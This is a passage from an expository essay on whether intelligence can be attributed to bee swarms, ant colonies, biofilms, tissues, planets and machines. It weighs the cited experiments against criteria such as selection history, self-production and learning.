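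Scouts also interfere with each other's dances. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and daubed the visitors to each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals, a butt of the head with a short beep, mostly from scouts of the other colour. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model that shows what these signals do. If x_A and x_B are the shares of scouts committed to two sites, and u is the uncommitted share, then for site A

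dx_A/dt = γu − αx_A + ρu·x_A − βx_A·x_B

The first term stands for scouts that find the site themselves, the second for those that lose interest, the third for recruitment by dancing, and the last for stop signals from the other camp. If the sites are equally good, the equation for B has the same constants, and subtracting one from the other gives

d(x_A − x_B)/dt = (ρu − α)(x_A − x_B)

The stop signals cancel out because they remove the same number of bees from each camp, but they still affect the outcome by returning those bees to the uncommitted pool. One camp's lead grows only if ρu is greater than α, meaning that dancing recruits scouts faster than they lose interest. Without stop signals, too few scouts remain uncommitted, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays in a tie. With enough stop signals, u rises and the camp with more dancers pulls ahead.

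*Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) adds that a swarm needs less stop-signalling to break a tie between better sites. A swarm therefore settles on one of two good sites but can stay undecided between two poor ones, which gives its scouts time to find something better.

In the final step, a scout that meets enough other scouts at the new site, perhaps 20 or 30, flies back and makes a piping sound that prompts the swarm to warm up its flight muscles. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this in 2004 by putting five good boxes close together instead of one. The scouts spread out among them, and the swarm took off much later, although the dancing had built up as usual. The bees were therefore responding to a quorum at the site rather than to agreement among the dancers.

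### Colonies against lone ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, often called rock ants, live in crevices and hollow acorns and have to move when their nest breaks. Scouts lead nestmates one at a time to a site they accept, and they start sooner when the site is better. Once enough ants are inside, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony, which is much faster. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes this switch as a quorum response. Experimenters can compare a single ant with its colony by making the ant choose a nest alone.

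In 2012 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt of Arizona State University offered colonies and lone ants either two nest sites or eight, half of them unsuitable. Inside Science's *When Ants Get Together to Make a Decision* (2012) reports that colonies chose a suitable site 90 per cent of the time in both cases. Lone ants did well with two sites, but with eight they chose a suitable one only half the time, no better than chance, as Science News notes. Each ant in the colonies had visited only one or two sites.

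Colonies are also more consistent than isolated ants. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) reports that adding an unattractive third nest, a decoy, made isolated ants switch their preference between two other nests, but colonies kept theirs. Decoys also had no effect in an earlier test on 26 colonies of a related species, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. Colonies spend their time more sensibly too. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that isolated ants took longer to choose between similar nests, where a mistake matters little, while colonies decided faster.

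But colonies do not always choose better than lone ants. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies did better when two nests differed slightly, and lone ants did better when the difference was large. In the paper's model, both results come from recruitment, which amplifies a small difference but can also lock the colony into an early error, as it did with the Argentine ants.

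Colonies apparently choose consistently because they mostly don't compare options, so a decoy can't distort the comparison. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed ants choosing between a good nest and a poor one. If a chooser compares options, it should take longer with two than with one. If support for each option builds separately until one reaches a threshold, two should take less time, just as the first of two buses tends to come sooner than one particular bus. Lone ants were slower with two nests and colonies were faster, which suggests that lone ants compare nests and colonies mostly don't. Both took the poor nest about equally often, 16 per cent of the time for lone ants and 18 per cent for colonies.

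The lone ant is therefore the stronger candidate for choice in the demanding sense. But the same reasoning may rule out starlings, because Kacelnik's earlier work found that their choices between foods fit the race model too. The 2018 paper also notes that workers rarely decide alone in nature, so an isolated ant may be a poor measure of what an ant can do.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

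A group and its members usually face different problems, so *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) recommends puzzles that researchers can scale to any group size. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used one that suits both longhorn crazy ants and people. Solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits only after a roundabout series of turns, and the obvious first move is wrong. The ants, which took the load for food, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) adds that some human groups wore masks and sunglasses and could not speak or gesture, so that they communicated mainly by pulling, as the ants did.

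Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* reports from the full paper that small groups of ants solved it about half the time and large groups always did, given enough attempts. Among people, about 60 per cent of individuals succeeded in under 13 attempts, compared with 17 per cent of silent groups and 75 per cent of groups that could talk. People did better than ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. People in silent groups tended to pull in the most obvious direction because they expected the others to. Talking helped, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* says groups that could talk did about as well as their average member.

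In Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. With 80 ants, one newcomer hardly changes the direction, so the load keeps going, slides along any wall it hits and eventually reaches the opening. A small group wobbles back and forth. The researchers call the large group's persistence a short-term group memory, though it is a memory only in the sense that the alignment of the pullers reflects where the load was heading. The ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the maze, so nothing suggests that the group learns.

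Too much persistence is also a problem. In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, more than 100 ants carrying a large ring could not get past a U-shaped barrier that groups carrying a smaller ring passed.

The same species also does something that looks more like foresight: while some ants haul a load, others remove gravel from the path ahead of it. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the gravel with small beads. Ants removed 259 beads in four trials with one large piece of food, and only 12 in six trials with crumbs, which a single ant can carry. Clearing helps large loads more. Beads in a narrow corridor raised the typical crossing time of a large load from 13 seconds to three minutes, but that of crumbs only from one second to two. Fresh pheromone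 marks trigger the clearing. Ants cleared beads near the marks even if they had never met the food, and sometimes when there was no food at all.

According to the paper, the goal exists only at the level of the group. No ant needs to have it, but the colony need not have it either, because an inherited rule, "clear pebbles near fresh marks", is enough to explain the behaviour. A colony that clears a path to nothing makes the same kind of error as *E. coli* in a flask of TMG.

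### Electrical signals in a biofilm

Bacteria often live in biofilms, dense colonies held together by a slime that the cells secrete. In 2015 Gürol Süel's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that cells in a *Bacillus subtilis* biofilm signal electrically. Cells deep inside run short of the nutrient glutamate because cells at the edge take it up first. The starved cells open a channel that releases potassium, which disturbs the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells. Those cells then have more trouble taking in glutamate, and they release potassium too. When the signal reaches the edge, the cells there take in less glutamate and grow more slowly. More glutamate then reaches the interior, the signal stops, and the cycle starts again some hours later. In mutants without a working channel, the signal faded with distance.

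A biofilm passes the umbrella test, since the cells at its edge have food but change their behaviour because other cells are starving. Two years later the group grew two biofilms on a shared supply of glutamate. The biofilms pulsed together when glutamate was plentiful and took turns when it was scarce.

### Whether a colony is a living thing

The broad definition attributes intelligence to living things, so it covers a colony only if the colony is itself a living thing. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that an ant colony is literally an organism. Whether he was right depends on what makes something a biological individual.

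Shared genes are the simplest criterion for what counts as one individual, since the cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, but they do not settle the question. Identical twins share their genes and are two individuals. Most workers in a honeybee colony are only half-sisters, because the queen mates with a dozen or more males, yet they coordinate well. Close kinship does help to explain how cooperation evolved.

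Another criterion is whether the members share a fate in natural selection, leaving descendants together or not at all. Gershenson notes that in insect swarms reproduction and selection occur at the level of the colony. A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, and when a worker lays an egg, other workers usually eat the egg. The 80 ants carrying a load are not an individual by this standard, because the team breaks up afterwards and has no offspring. The team is more like a temporary organ of the colony. A biofilm is a borderline case, since its cells cooperate but each keeps dividing separately, and some leave as spores.

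The third possibility is integration of information. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, defines an individual by the goals it can pursue, and draws its boundary around the events it can measure and try to affect. This definition directly covers the biofilm and the team of 80. It also covers 26 strangers carrying a T-shaped object on wheels, and perhaps two biofilms taking turns at one supply. Gershenson accepts that an observer decides where an agent's boundaries lie, but then a biologist could not be wrong about them.

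The definition seems to require both integration and shared fate. Integration shows that the group processes the information, and shared fate shows that its response is adaptive for the group, not just for each member separately. A honeybee colony has both. A committee usually has only integration, so it may be intelligent in the everyday sense, but the biological definition does not apply to it as a unit.

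### Tissues that build a body

The same question arises inside an organism. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, writes that "all intelligence is collective intelligence", and gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells touch the lever and gut cells absorb the food, but no cell has both experiences, so the memory that connects them belongs to the rat as a whole.

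This is a good argument that groups of cells can be intelligent. Levin makes the bolder claim that tissues without neurons pursue goals too. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen faces, and then measured the positions of the facial parts as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, the jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shape and place by routes they never take in a normal tadpole. Levin reported in 2019 that the structures stop moving when they reach a correct frog face. If each part had simply moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the faces would have ended up misshapen in a different way.

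Levin borrows the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), which he wrote with Robert Chis-Ciure, presents a numerical measure of such abilities. A goal here, as in engineering, is a state towards which a feedback system corrects itself. The tadpole's face fits this definition well, and the experiment shows error correction that no single cell could manage, because a face is an arrangement of many cells. But the tissue did not set the target, which was inherited through the frog's lineage, and only the frog benefits from reaching it. By the standard of shared fate, the tissue is therefore at most part of an intelligent thing. Tumours are an exception, because their cells stop serving the body, and a few tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils have spread from animal to animal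 as lineages of their own.

### Whether a planet could be intelligent

*Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) extends the idea to whole planets. It defines planetary intelligence roughly as collective knowledge that operates across a planet and becomes part of how its systems work. The University of Rochester's *Can a planet have a mind of its own?* presents this as a thought experiment with four stages, from an early Earth whose microbes had little effect on the planet to a possible future in which technology helps to keep it habitable. In this scheme, humanity now changes the whole planet but cannot steer it. The idea is therefore partly a recommendation, and it could be useful without proof that the Earth is intelligent now. But Gershenson thinks the usefulness of comparing the globe to a brain "remains to be demonstrated".

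Life does regulate some conditions on Earth, but simple processes can produce regulation. In 1983 James Lovelock and Andrew Watson modelled a planet with only black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb heat and spread when it is cold, while white ones reflect it and spread when it is hot. Ordinary competition between them is enough to keep the temperature nearly steady as the sun brightens. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle had already objected to Lovelock's idea of a self-regulating Earth because planets have no offspring and no rivals, so natural selection cannot have improved their regulation.

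This limits how far the definition extends, but only if "adaptive" is defined carefully. A response should count as adaptive only if it comes from a mechanism that selection shaped because it helped things of that kind. Mules and bee colonies can then qualify, because a mule inherits its senses from horses and donkeys, and a colony inherits its dances and stop signals from earlier colonies. The Earth does not qualify, because it inherits nothing from earlier Earths. Defining "adaptive" as having offspring would exclude mules however quickly they learned, and defining it as tending to survive might include the Earth.

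The rule is principled for anyone who defines intelligence by survival and reproduction. It won't persuade Levin, who defines individuals by their goals, and it may not exclude planets permanently. Doolittle has more recently argued that selection can act on things that last without reproducing, if unstable ones disappear and stable ones remain. Testing this on planets would require comparing many that have life, and astronomers know of only one.

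## Whether the definition includes too much

Requiring that selection shaped a response keeps the Earth out of the broad definition, but it lets in bacteria, plants and probably everything else with genes. "Should we consider everything to be intelligent now?" asks Adee, and a critic can turn the question into an argument:

1. Every organism has to respond adaptively to information in order to stay alive.
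2. Whatever responds adaptively to information is intelligent, by the broad definition.
3. Therefore, every organism is intelligent.
4. Within biology, therefore, "intelligent" marks nothing that "alive" does not already mark.

Another objection is that the definition would not even separate living things from machines. A thermostat, a simple robot and a solar panel that follows the sun all detect something, process the signal and respond, so they would count as intelligent. Strictly, this objection and the complaint that "intelligent" would apply to the same things as "alive" cannot both be right, because thermostats are not alive. But a defender of the definition would not want either result.

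### Spores, parasites and viruses

Support for the first premise usually comes from physics. Lyon and Opie (2007) point out that organisms exist far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which nothing further happens, and must work constantly to stay out of it. Lyon told the Finding Genius Podcast that "you can't stay alive" without cognition. *Grounding cognition* adds that an organism can maintain itself only if it controls its own processes, and treats this control as decision-making.

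The fact that an organism stays alive does not by itself show that it uses information. A candle flame also keeps itself going far from equilibrium, by melting the wax that feeds it, but it senses nothing. In perfectly constant surroundings, a cell could in principle survive without sensing anything, by running every reaction at a fixed rate. The premise that all living things use information to stay alive is therefore a claim about the actual world, and an organism that regulated nothing would refute it. In the actual world, as Reid notes, organisms without brains do not have safer or steadier surroundings than animals do.

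Even a dormant bacterial spore can add up signals over time. When *Bacillus subtilis* starves, it can pack its DNA into a tough coat and shut down almost all its chemistry for years. The spore keeps receptors for nutrients and germinates when they detect enough. In 2022, Gürol Süel's group gave spores pulses of nutrient too brief to wake most of them. Each pulse let some of the spore's stored potassium escape, which brought the spore closer to germinating at the next pulse.

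Strict parasites are not counterexamples to the premise either. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in the human urinary and genital tracts, has only about 500 genes and lacks the two-part signalling systems that most bacteria use, but it still makes more protective proteins when it gets hot. Its dependence on a host does not make it less alive. Fields and Levin (2025) observe in *Life, its origin, and its distribution* that most domestic animals also rely on people to survive and reproduce.

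Viruses cause a different problem, because some of them meet the broad definition but many biologists do not regard viruses as alive. A virus particle does almost nothing outside a cell, but some viruses respond to conditions in useful ways once they are inside one. In 2017 Rotem Sorek's group at the Weizmann Institute found that certain viruses of *Bacillus* release a small peptide as they infect cells. When the peptide is scarce, the viruses multiply and burst their hosts. When it is plentiful, which is a sign that uninfected hosts are running out, more of them insert their DNA into the host's chromosome and become dormant. If those biologists are right, the definition extends intelligence slightly beyond life, even if thermostats are excluded.

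The first premise of the triviality argument is probably true of every organism if modest regulation counts as responding to information. It is false if the individual must revise its own rule because of results. The argument therefore affects only the permissive form of the definition, but defenders need that form to call all life intelligent.

### Universality as a discovery

Even if every organism is intelligent, the critic's conclusion that the word marks nothing new does not follow. Every bacterium has both a membrane and protein-building ribosomes, but biologists still need both descriptions. Oest's *Life–Mind Continuity* similarly separates the question of whether life and mind occur in the same things from the question of whether the properties that make something alive also help to give it a mind.

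Trewavas and Lyon regard universality as the finding, not as a defect in the definition. Trewavas calls intelligence "a fundamental property for all life", and Lyon cites Darwin's principle that biological functions differ "in form but not in kind". Lyon again uses respiration as the comparison.

This reply is clearly right that nobody could have known in advance that even spores and stripped-down parasites respond to signals. But biologists can already report that discovery by saying that all known cells regulate themselves. Calling this regulation "intelligence" adds the claim that it is a simpler form of the same function as animal intelligence, and that claim needs its own evidence. Biologists know what would count against such a claim about respiration. In 2020 they found that an animal, the salmon parasite *Henneguya salminicola*, has lost its mitochondrial genome and apparently cannot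 respire with oxygen. It is much harder to say what an organism without intelligence would be like, other than one that regulates nothing.

Comparisons between species could supply some of that evidence. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, are sympathetic to research on cognition in simple organisms but warn against assuming that all organisms have it. If every living thing has the same cognitive abilities, their last common ancestor presumably had them too. But similar abilities can also evolve separately, as wings did in birds and bats, and only a careful comparison of lineages can distinguish shared inheritance from separate evolution. Even where organisms share a mechanism, as bacteria in biofilms and neurons in brains both signal with potassium channels, biologists would still have to explain why the resulting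 kinds of memory differ so much.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also see a drawback for research. If cognition is by definition as old as life, the main puzzle about its evolution becomes the origin of life, and everything afterwards is elaboration. This seems a little too harsh, since the elaboration includes nervous systems and language, but the definition would not help anyone explain them.

Another reply is that intelligence is universal but varies in degree. Every object has mass, but the word is still useful because objects have different amounts of it. This answers the triviality argument if somebody can measure the amounts of intelligence. However, there is no obvious reason for a scale to start at the first cell. Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest that the continuum of cognition might begin earlier, in networks of molecules or in materials. The forum post *Intelligence is adaptive control of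 energy* proposes that a thermostat is "maybe one-thousandth intelligent if you squint", so allowing degrees makes the problem of machines worse.

### Thermostats, solar panels and robots

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. The strip bends until it breaks an electrical contact, which turns off the heating. A simple sun-following panel has two light sensors with a partition between them. When one sensor receives more light than the other, a motor turns the panel until both receive the same amount, much as Loeb thought a moth steers towards a lamp.

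Robots can do more. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots called tortoises in Bristol. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two valves. It steered towards moderate light, avoided bright light and worked its way around obstacles. When its battery ran low, it stopped avoiding bright light and could return to a lit hutch to recharge. The plant ecologist Jochen Schenk writes on The Plant Connection that a simple robot with a camera or a chemical sensor could do what a bean seedling does when it finds a pole, or what a root does when it finds nutrients in a maze.

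*Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* discusses self-propelled, non-living materials that follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups without any circuit. In 2010 chemists at Northwestern University put an oil droplet in a maze with acid at the exit, and the droplet followed the acid gradient to the exit. This is another reason not to treat a slime mould's success with mazes as strong evidence of intelligence.

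The obvious defence is that a thermostat's response is not adaptive for the thermostat. Switching off the heating keeps people comfortable, and the device keeps doing it even though the switching eventually wears it out. This excludes the thermostat but not every machine. Large solar trackers often measure the wind and turn their panels to a safer angle in a gale, which protects them much as folding its leaves protects *Mimosa*. Walter's tortoise kept itself running by recharging. If an adaptive response is one that helps a thing to last, the tracker and the tortoise both respond adaptively.

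The condition that selection shaped the response excludes trackers, because engineers designed them. But the distinction is not perfectly clear, since manufacturers copy designs that work and drop those that fail. Farmers did something similar with wheat, whose ears hold on to their ripe grain because this suited the people harvesting it. However, a wheat plant passes on its own genes, whereas a new tracker gets its design from a drawing and not from an older tracker. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns only where the response came from. The tracker may use information just as well as the wheat does.

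Fields and Levin avoid the problem by accepting that the machines qualify, along with much else. They rely on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework from neuroscience. In their version, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings for a time must keep its exchanges with them within certain bounds, and a physicist can describe it as predicting those exchanges and acting to keep them within those bounds. Everything that persists is therefore cognitive to some degree, though rocks and electrons only negligibly. Fields and Levin deny that this "devalues" the concept, because scientists can still test how useful the tools of behavioural science are for each system.

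This gives researchers something to test. Knowing a thermostat's target temperature helps predict what it will do, while attributing a goal to a rock adds nothing to the physics. But the test shows when it is useful to describe a thing as cognitive, and it would work equally well if rocks were not cognitive at all. Even the psychologist Howard Gardner, who broadened the concept of intelligence with his theory of multiple intelligences, has doubts about expanding it this way. *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024), from Gardner's project Multiple Intelligences Oasis, describes recent efforts as stretching the concept "perhaps to the breaking point" and asks anyone who proposes a new intelligence to be willing to reach a negative conclusion.

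### Self-production as the dividing line

Most defenders of the broad definition want to limit intelligence to living things, and they often do so by wording the definition to cover only organisms. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) defines intelligence as an ability of "an organism" to learn, solve problems and adapt, which excludes machines however well they do these things. It argues that materials which store information and adapt have only "proto-cognition", because they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them.

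The idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's membrane holds in the enzymes, and the enzymes help to make the molecules of the membrane. Each part depends on other parts that it helps to produce, and the cell sustains this process by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. Maturana and Varela concluded that "Living systems are cognitive systems". In an interview for Brain Inspired, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave defends a related account called closure of constraints. An enzyme directs a reaction without being used up, so it constrains the reaction, and in an organism such constraints maintain one another.

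The philosopher Evan Thompson argues in Nautilus' *What Is Intelligence?*, an account of a meeting in Tuscany, that living things have problems because they need to go on living. On his view, nothing matters to an AI system, because it is not built out of the consequences of its own actions. *Naturalizing relevance realization* similarly holds that organisms set their own goals through the way they are organised, and that no algorithm can fully capture this.

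Self-production deals well with the solar tracker, which can protect its motor from the wind but cannot grow a new one. When *E. coli* wastes material on enzymes for a sugar that is not there, the loss falls on the very system that made the mistake. The condition is therefore a plausible way to explain what "adaptive" means, because it identifies something that can benefit. However, it does not pick out the same things as a history of selection:

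| Case | Responds to signals | Selection shaped the response | Produces its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dormant spore | Yes | Yes | Not while dormant |
| *Bacillus* virus | Yes, inside a host | Yes | No, the host makes them |
| Solar tracker | Yes | No, engineers designed it | No |
| Future cell with wholly designed parts | Yes, if designed to | No | Yes |

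A defender has to choose between the two conditions or require both. Self-production has to apply to the whole life cycle, or a spore would stop being intelligent during the months when it is counting pulses of nutrient. It also comes in degrees, since people cannot make their own vitamin C and parasites import far more of what they need. Fields and Levin ask whether a computer made of organic parts and kept inside a human body would still seem a lifeless artefact. This suggests that the border will have unclear cases, though a bacterium still differs from a laptop.

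A larger problem is that self-production does not measure how well an organism handles information. A bacterium with three signalling systems produces itself as completely as one with hundreds. The condition gives a reason to say that a response is good for the organism. But a poor response to a threat can matter to an organism as much as a clever one, so an organism can have a great deal at stake and very little intelligence.

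One can also accept that only living things have minds without accepting that all of them do. Oest sets out two versions of the continuity between life and mind, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. On the weak version, anything with a mind is alive, but many living things have no mind. On the strong version, mind is an enriched form of the organisation that all life has. Even the strong version does not imply that every organism is intelligent, because intelligence might require the enrichment. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo, two of the researchers closest to Thompson's approach, accept that organisms make sense of their surroundings but hold that cognition also needs a nervous system.

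The restriction also has an awkward result for artificial systems. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* objects that treating life and mind as the same thing makes artificial cognitive systems impossible by definition, although building them has always been an aim of cognitive science. This is slightly overstated, because an artificial system that produced itself would qualify, but it is right about existing machines. The forum post on energy notes that a language model can write a sonnet and debug a program but cannot feed itself or repair its servers. On the self-production view, the model is not intelligent and a yeast cell is. The yeast may have something important that the model lacks, but "intelligence" is an odd name for it, and Carnap's preference for staying close to ordinary use counts against using the word this way.

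Without the word "living", the definition covers some machines. Defenders who keep the word have to justify it by a history of selection or by self-production, and neither is a way of responding to information.

### The charge of prejudice

Defenders of the broad definition object in turn that strict definitions settle in advance a question that experiments should settle. Segundo Ortin (2025) makes this case for plants in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition*, criticizing the philosophers Fred Adams, who compared plants to garage doors that open when triggered, and Patricia Churchland, who wrote that "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid."

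Segundo Ortin's best reply to the comparison between plants and garage doors is a 2017 experiment on the creeping plant *Potentilla reptans*. Michal Gruntman and colleagues simulated three kinds of neighbours. Where the plants could outgrow their neighbours, they grew upwards. Among tall, dense neighbours they produced more leaf area, which helps them tolerate shade. Among tall but sparse neighbours they sent out longer runners sideways. A garage door does nothing like this, so the comparison understates what plants can do. A better machine might still match them. A solar tracker already uses information about both light and wind, and an engineer could give it three settings.

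The charge of human-centred bias is more general. Lyon argues that cognition may be the only biological function that scientists judge by comparison with a single species. Memory in the broad biological sense is keeping information for any length of time, while the narrow human sense covers only information that is no longer tied to the immediate stimulus. Segundo Ortin uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for a worse mistake, holding other species to an idealised picture of human performance. Adams, for instance, thinks that real cognition requires beliefs and concepts, a standard that human infants might not meet. Trewavas adds that people see nature through "animal-tinted glasses".

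A separate charge is that limiting cognition to organisms with brains reflects a bias. Reid finds it "strange" to reserve the word "cognition" for the minority of organisms that have neurons, when all organisms could gain from storing and using information. Segundo Ortin points out that even if all the familiar examples of cognition involve brains, this doesn't show that cognition needs one, since different materials might do the same job.

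A case from genetics shows how an expectation like this can discourage research. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that searching for corresponding genes was "quite futile" except in very close relatives. As Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims recount, biologists found in the 1980s that the *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail, occur across the animal kingdom. Mayr's view was a prediction, and this discovery refuted it. If he had instead defined "corresponding genes" as something that only close relatives have, the discovery could not have refuted his view.

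Accusing someone of bias does not show that their criterion is wrong. People learned the word "intelligence" by applying it to one another, and a definition has to start from some examples. The broad definition can also prejudge whether all living things are intelligent. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims argue that limiting cognition to animals with neurons and granting it to all life both risk settling an empirical question by definition. They prefer working definitions that researchers can revise as results come in.

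How much a strict criterion prejudges the question depends on what it requires. Any organism can be tested for learning, and *Stentor* has passed a simple test. But requiring neurons rules out plants before any experiment, and a critic who requires them still has to show that nothing else can do what neurons do.

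## Narrower criteria: learning, representation and nervous systems

Critics who find the definition too broad usually add a condition. Most of these conditions began as tests for cognition, and they restrict intelligence only for people who treat it as a kind of cognition, as Rosciglione does. Taiz can deny that plants have cognition and still call them intelligent. Florka (2025) similarly argues in *Do Plants Have Cognition?* that plants have an intelligence rooted in flexible growth and metabolism, but no cognition.

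### Flexible selection among responses

Rosciglione sets four thresholds for minimal cognition, and an organism has to pass all of them: context-dependent integration of several signals, flexible selection among responses, use of information from beyond the present stimulus, and adjustment by the whole organism that a simple stimulus-response description does not capture. Intelligence in Rosciglione's sense depends mainly on flexible selection. The argument for thresholds is that metabolism, the upkeep of a stable internal state and growth that varies with conditions all help an organism survive. If all of these were cognitive, the word would be of little use to biologists. The thresholds are defined without reference to consciousness, representation or neurons, so an experimenter can apply them to any organism.

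These narrower criteria are harder to apply than they look. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe a 2008 experiment in which *Arabidopsis* seedlings grew in bottles with ordinary agar on top and salty agar below. The roots grew down with gravity, then curved back up before they reached the salty layer, so they had responded to salt and gravity together. But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that strong salt may override gravity. In that case the plant needs only a weighted sum, in which gravity directs growth down, salt directs it up, and the root follows the stronger signal. The *lac* operon can combine its two sugars in the same way, with lactose promoting enzyme production and glucose inhibiting it.

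In a 2010 experiment with the weed *Abutilon theophrasti*, plants that grew alone spread their roots widely regardless of where the nutrients were. Plants that shared a pot with a competitor restricted their roots, in a way that depended on the nutrients' location. This response is more complicated because the effect of one signal depends on the other. A weighted sum of the two signals can still produce it if the plant changes its growth only when the total passes a threshold that neither signal reaches alone.

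Integration is much clearer when a signal has one effect alone and the opposite effect in combination with another. In 2001 Nina Deisig, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to stick out their tongues for either of two odours, each paired with sugar water, but not for a mixture of the two, which came without it. A weighted sum of the two odours can't produce that result unless the bees also respond to plain air.

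Rosciglione therefore lists root foraging as only a possible candidate for minimal cognition until there is evidence of flexible selection. Rosciglione adds that anyone who reports a decision should specify the alternatives, the information available to the organism and the measure of a good choice, and should control for simpler explanations. The experiment in which pea plants divided their roots between a steady pot and a fluctuating one comes close to this standard, but lacks a control for the shape of the growth curve.

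The main weakness of the thresholds is that, like the terms of the broad definition, they can be read loosely or strictly. On a loose reading, *E. coli* passes all four, because several kinds of receptor feed its signalling pathway, it can run or tumble, its methyl groups record the recent past, and it moves as a unit. Someone who wants to exclude bacteria can reply that a choice fixed by an inherited rule is not flexible. This is reasonable, but it requires the organism to be able to change the rule, which is a test of learning.

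### Learning within a lifetime

By this criterion, an organism is intelligent only if its own experience changes its later responses in a way that suits its circumstances better. Changes due to tiredness, injury or ageing do not count. Darwin reported a similar condition from Romanes. The criterion has the advantage of requiring the individual, not just its lineage, to have adapted.

How strict the criterion is depends on the kind of learning it requires. Habituation is probably too weak a test. In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer studied the reflex that pulls back the hind leg in cats whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain. The reflex weakened when they repeated a mild stimulus, recovered with rest, and returned after a stronger stimulus. Their list of such features became the usual standard for habituation, including in *Stentor*. If meeting that standard were enough,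 a severed length of spinal cord would be intelligent. Habituation also only weakens an existing response, so it cannot give the organism a new way of dealing with a problem.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe a much more demanding ability, which they call unlimited, or open-ended, associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about a new combination of features or a new sequence of actions that its species has no inherited response to. It can link a stimulus to a delayed outcome and revise the value it gives a stimulus when the outcome changes. It can also build on what it has learned, so if a bell has come to signal food, a light that signals the bell can become attractive too. Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute this ability to most vertebrates, to some arthropods, including honeybees, and to octopuses and their relatives.

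This is probably too strong a test of intelligence. Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed it as a sign of minimal consciousness, and intelligence has no obvious reason to begin at the same point. The test would also exclude animals that learn useful things in simpler ways. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put Caribbean box jellyfish, which live among mangrove roots, in a round tank with grey stripes that resembled distant roots. At first the jellyfish often bumped into the wall. Within minutes they kept farther away and more often turned in time, apparently because they had learned to associate the stripes with collisions. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they could learn about arbitrary combinations or build one lesson on another.

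Ordinary associative learning, tested with unpaired controls, seems a reasonable middle course. It excludes *E. coli* and, for now, plants and single cells, for which reports of conditioning remain unconfirmed. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report a different sceptical argument, that there is no conclusive evidence that "learning" without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study under that name. This seems to expect too much in advance, because the behavioural tests compare trained organisms with controls and do not refer to neurons. An amoeba that passed them in several laboratories would have learned in the sense the tests measure.

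One objection to any learning criterion is that inheritance shapes what animals learn. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that the experimenters then made ill avoided the sweet taste but not the lights and noise, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the lights and noise but not the taste. Rats apparently inherit a tendency to associate illness with food. But a rat still has to eat a particular food and fall ill before it avoids that food, so the objection does not rule out a learning criterion.

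The jumping spider *Portia* is a harder case for the view that intelligence requires learning. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders look at prey from a platform, where they could see two routes but only one led to the prey. The spiders usually took the correct route, even when they first had to walk away from the prey and lose sight of it. They had no series of rewarded trials beforehand, so their solution seems intelligent for a reason other than learning. Learning therefore seems to be good evidence of intelligence but not a necessary part of it.

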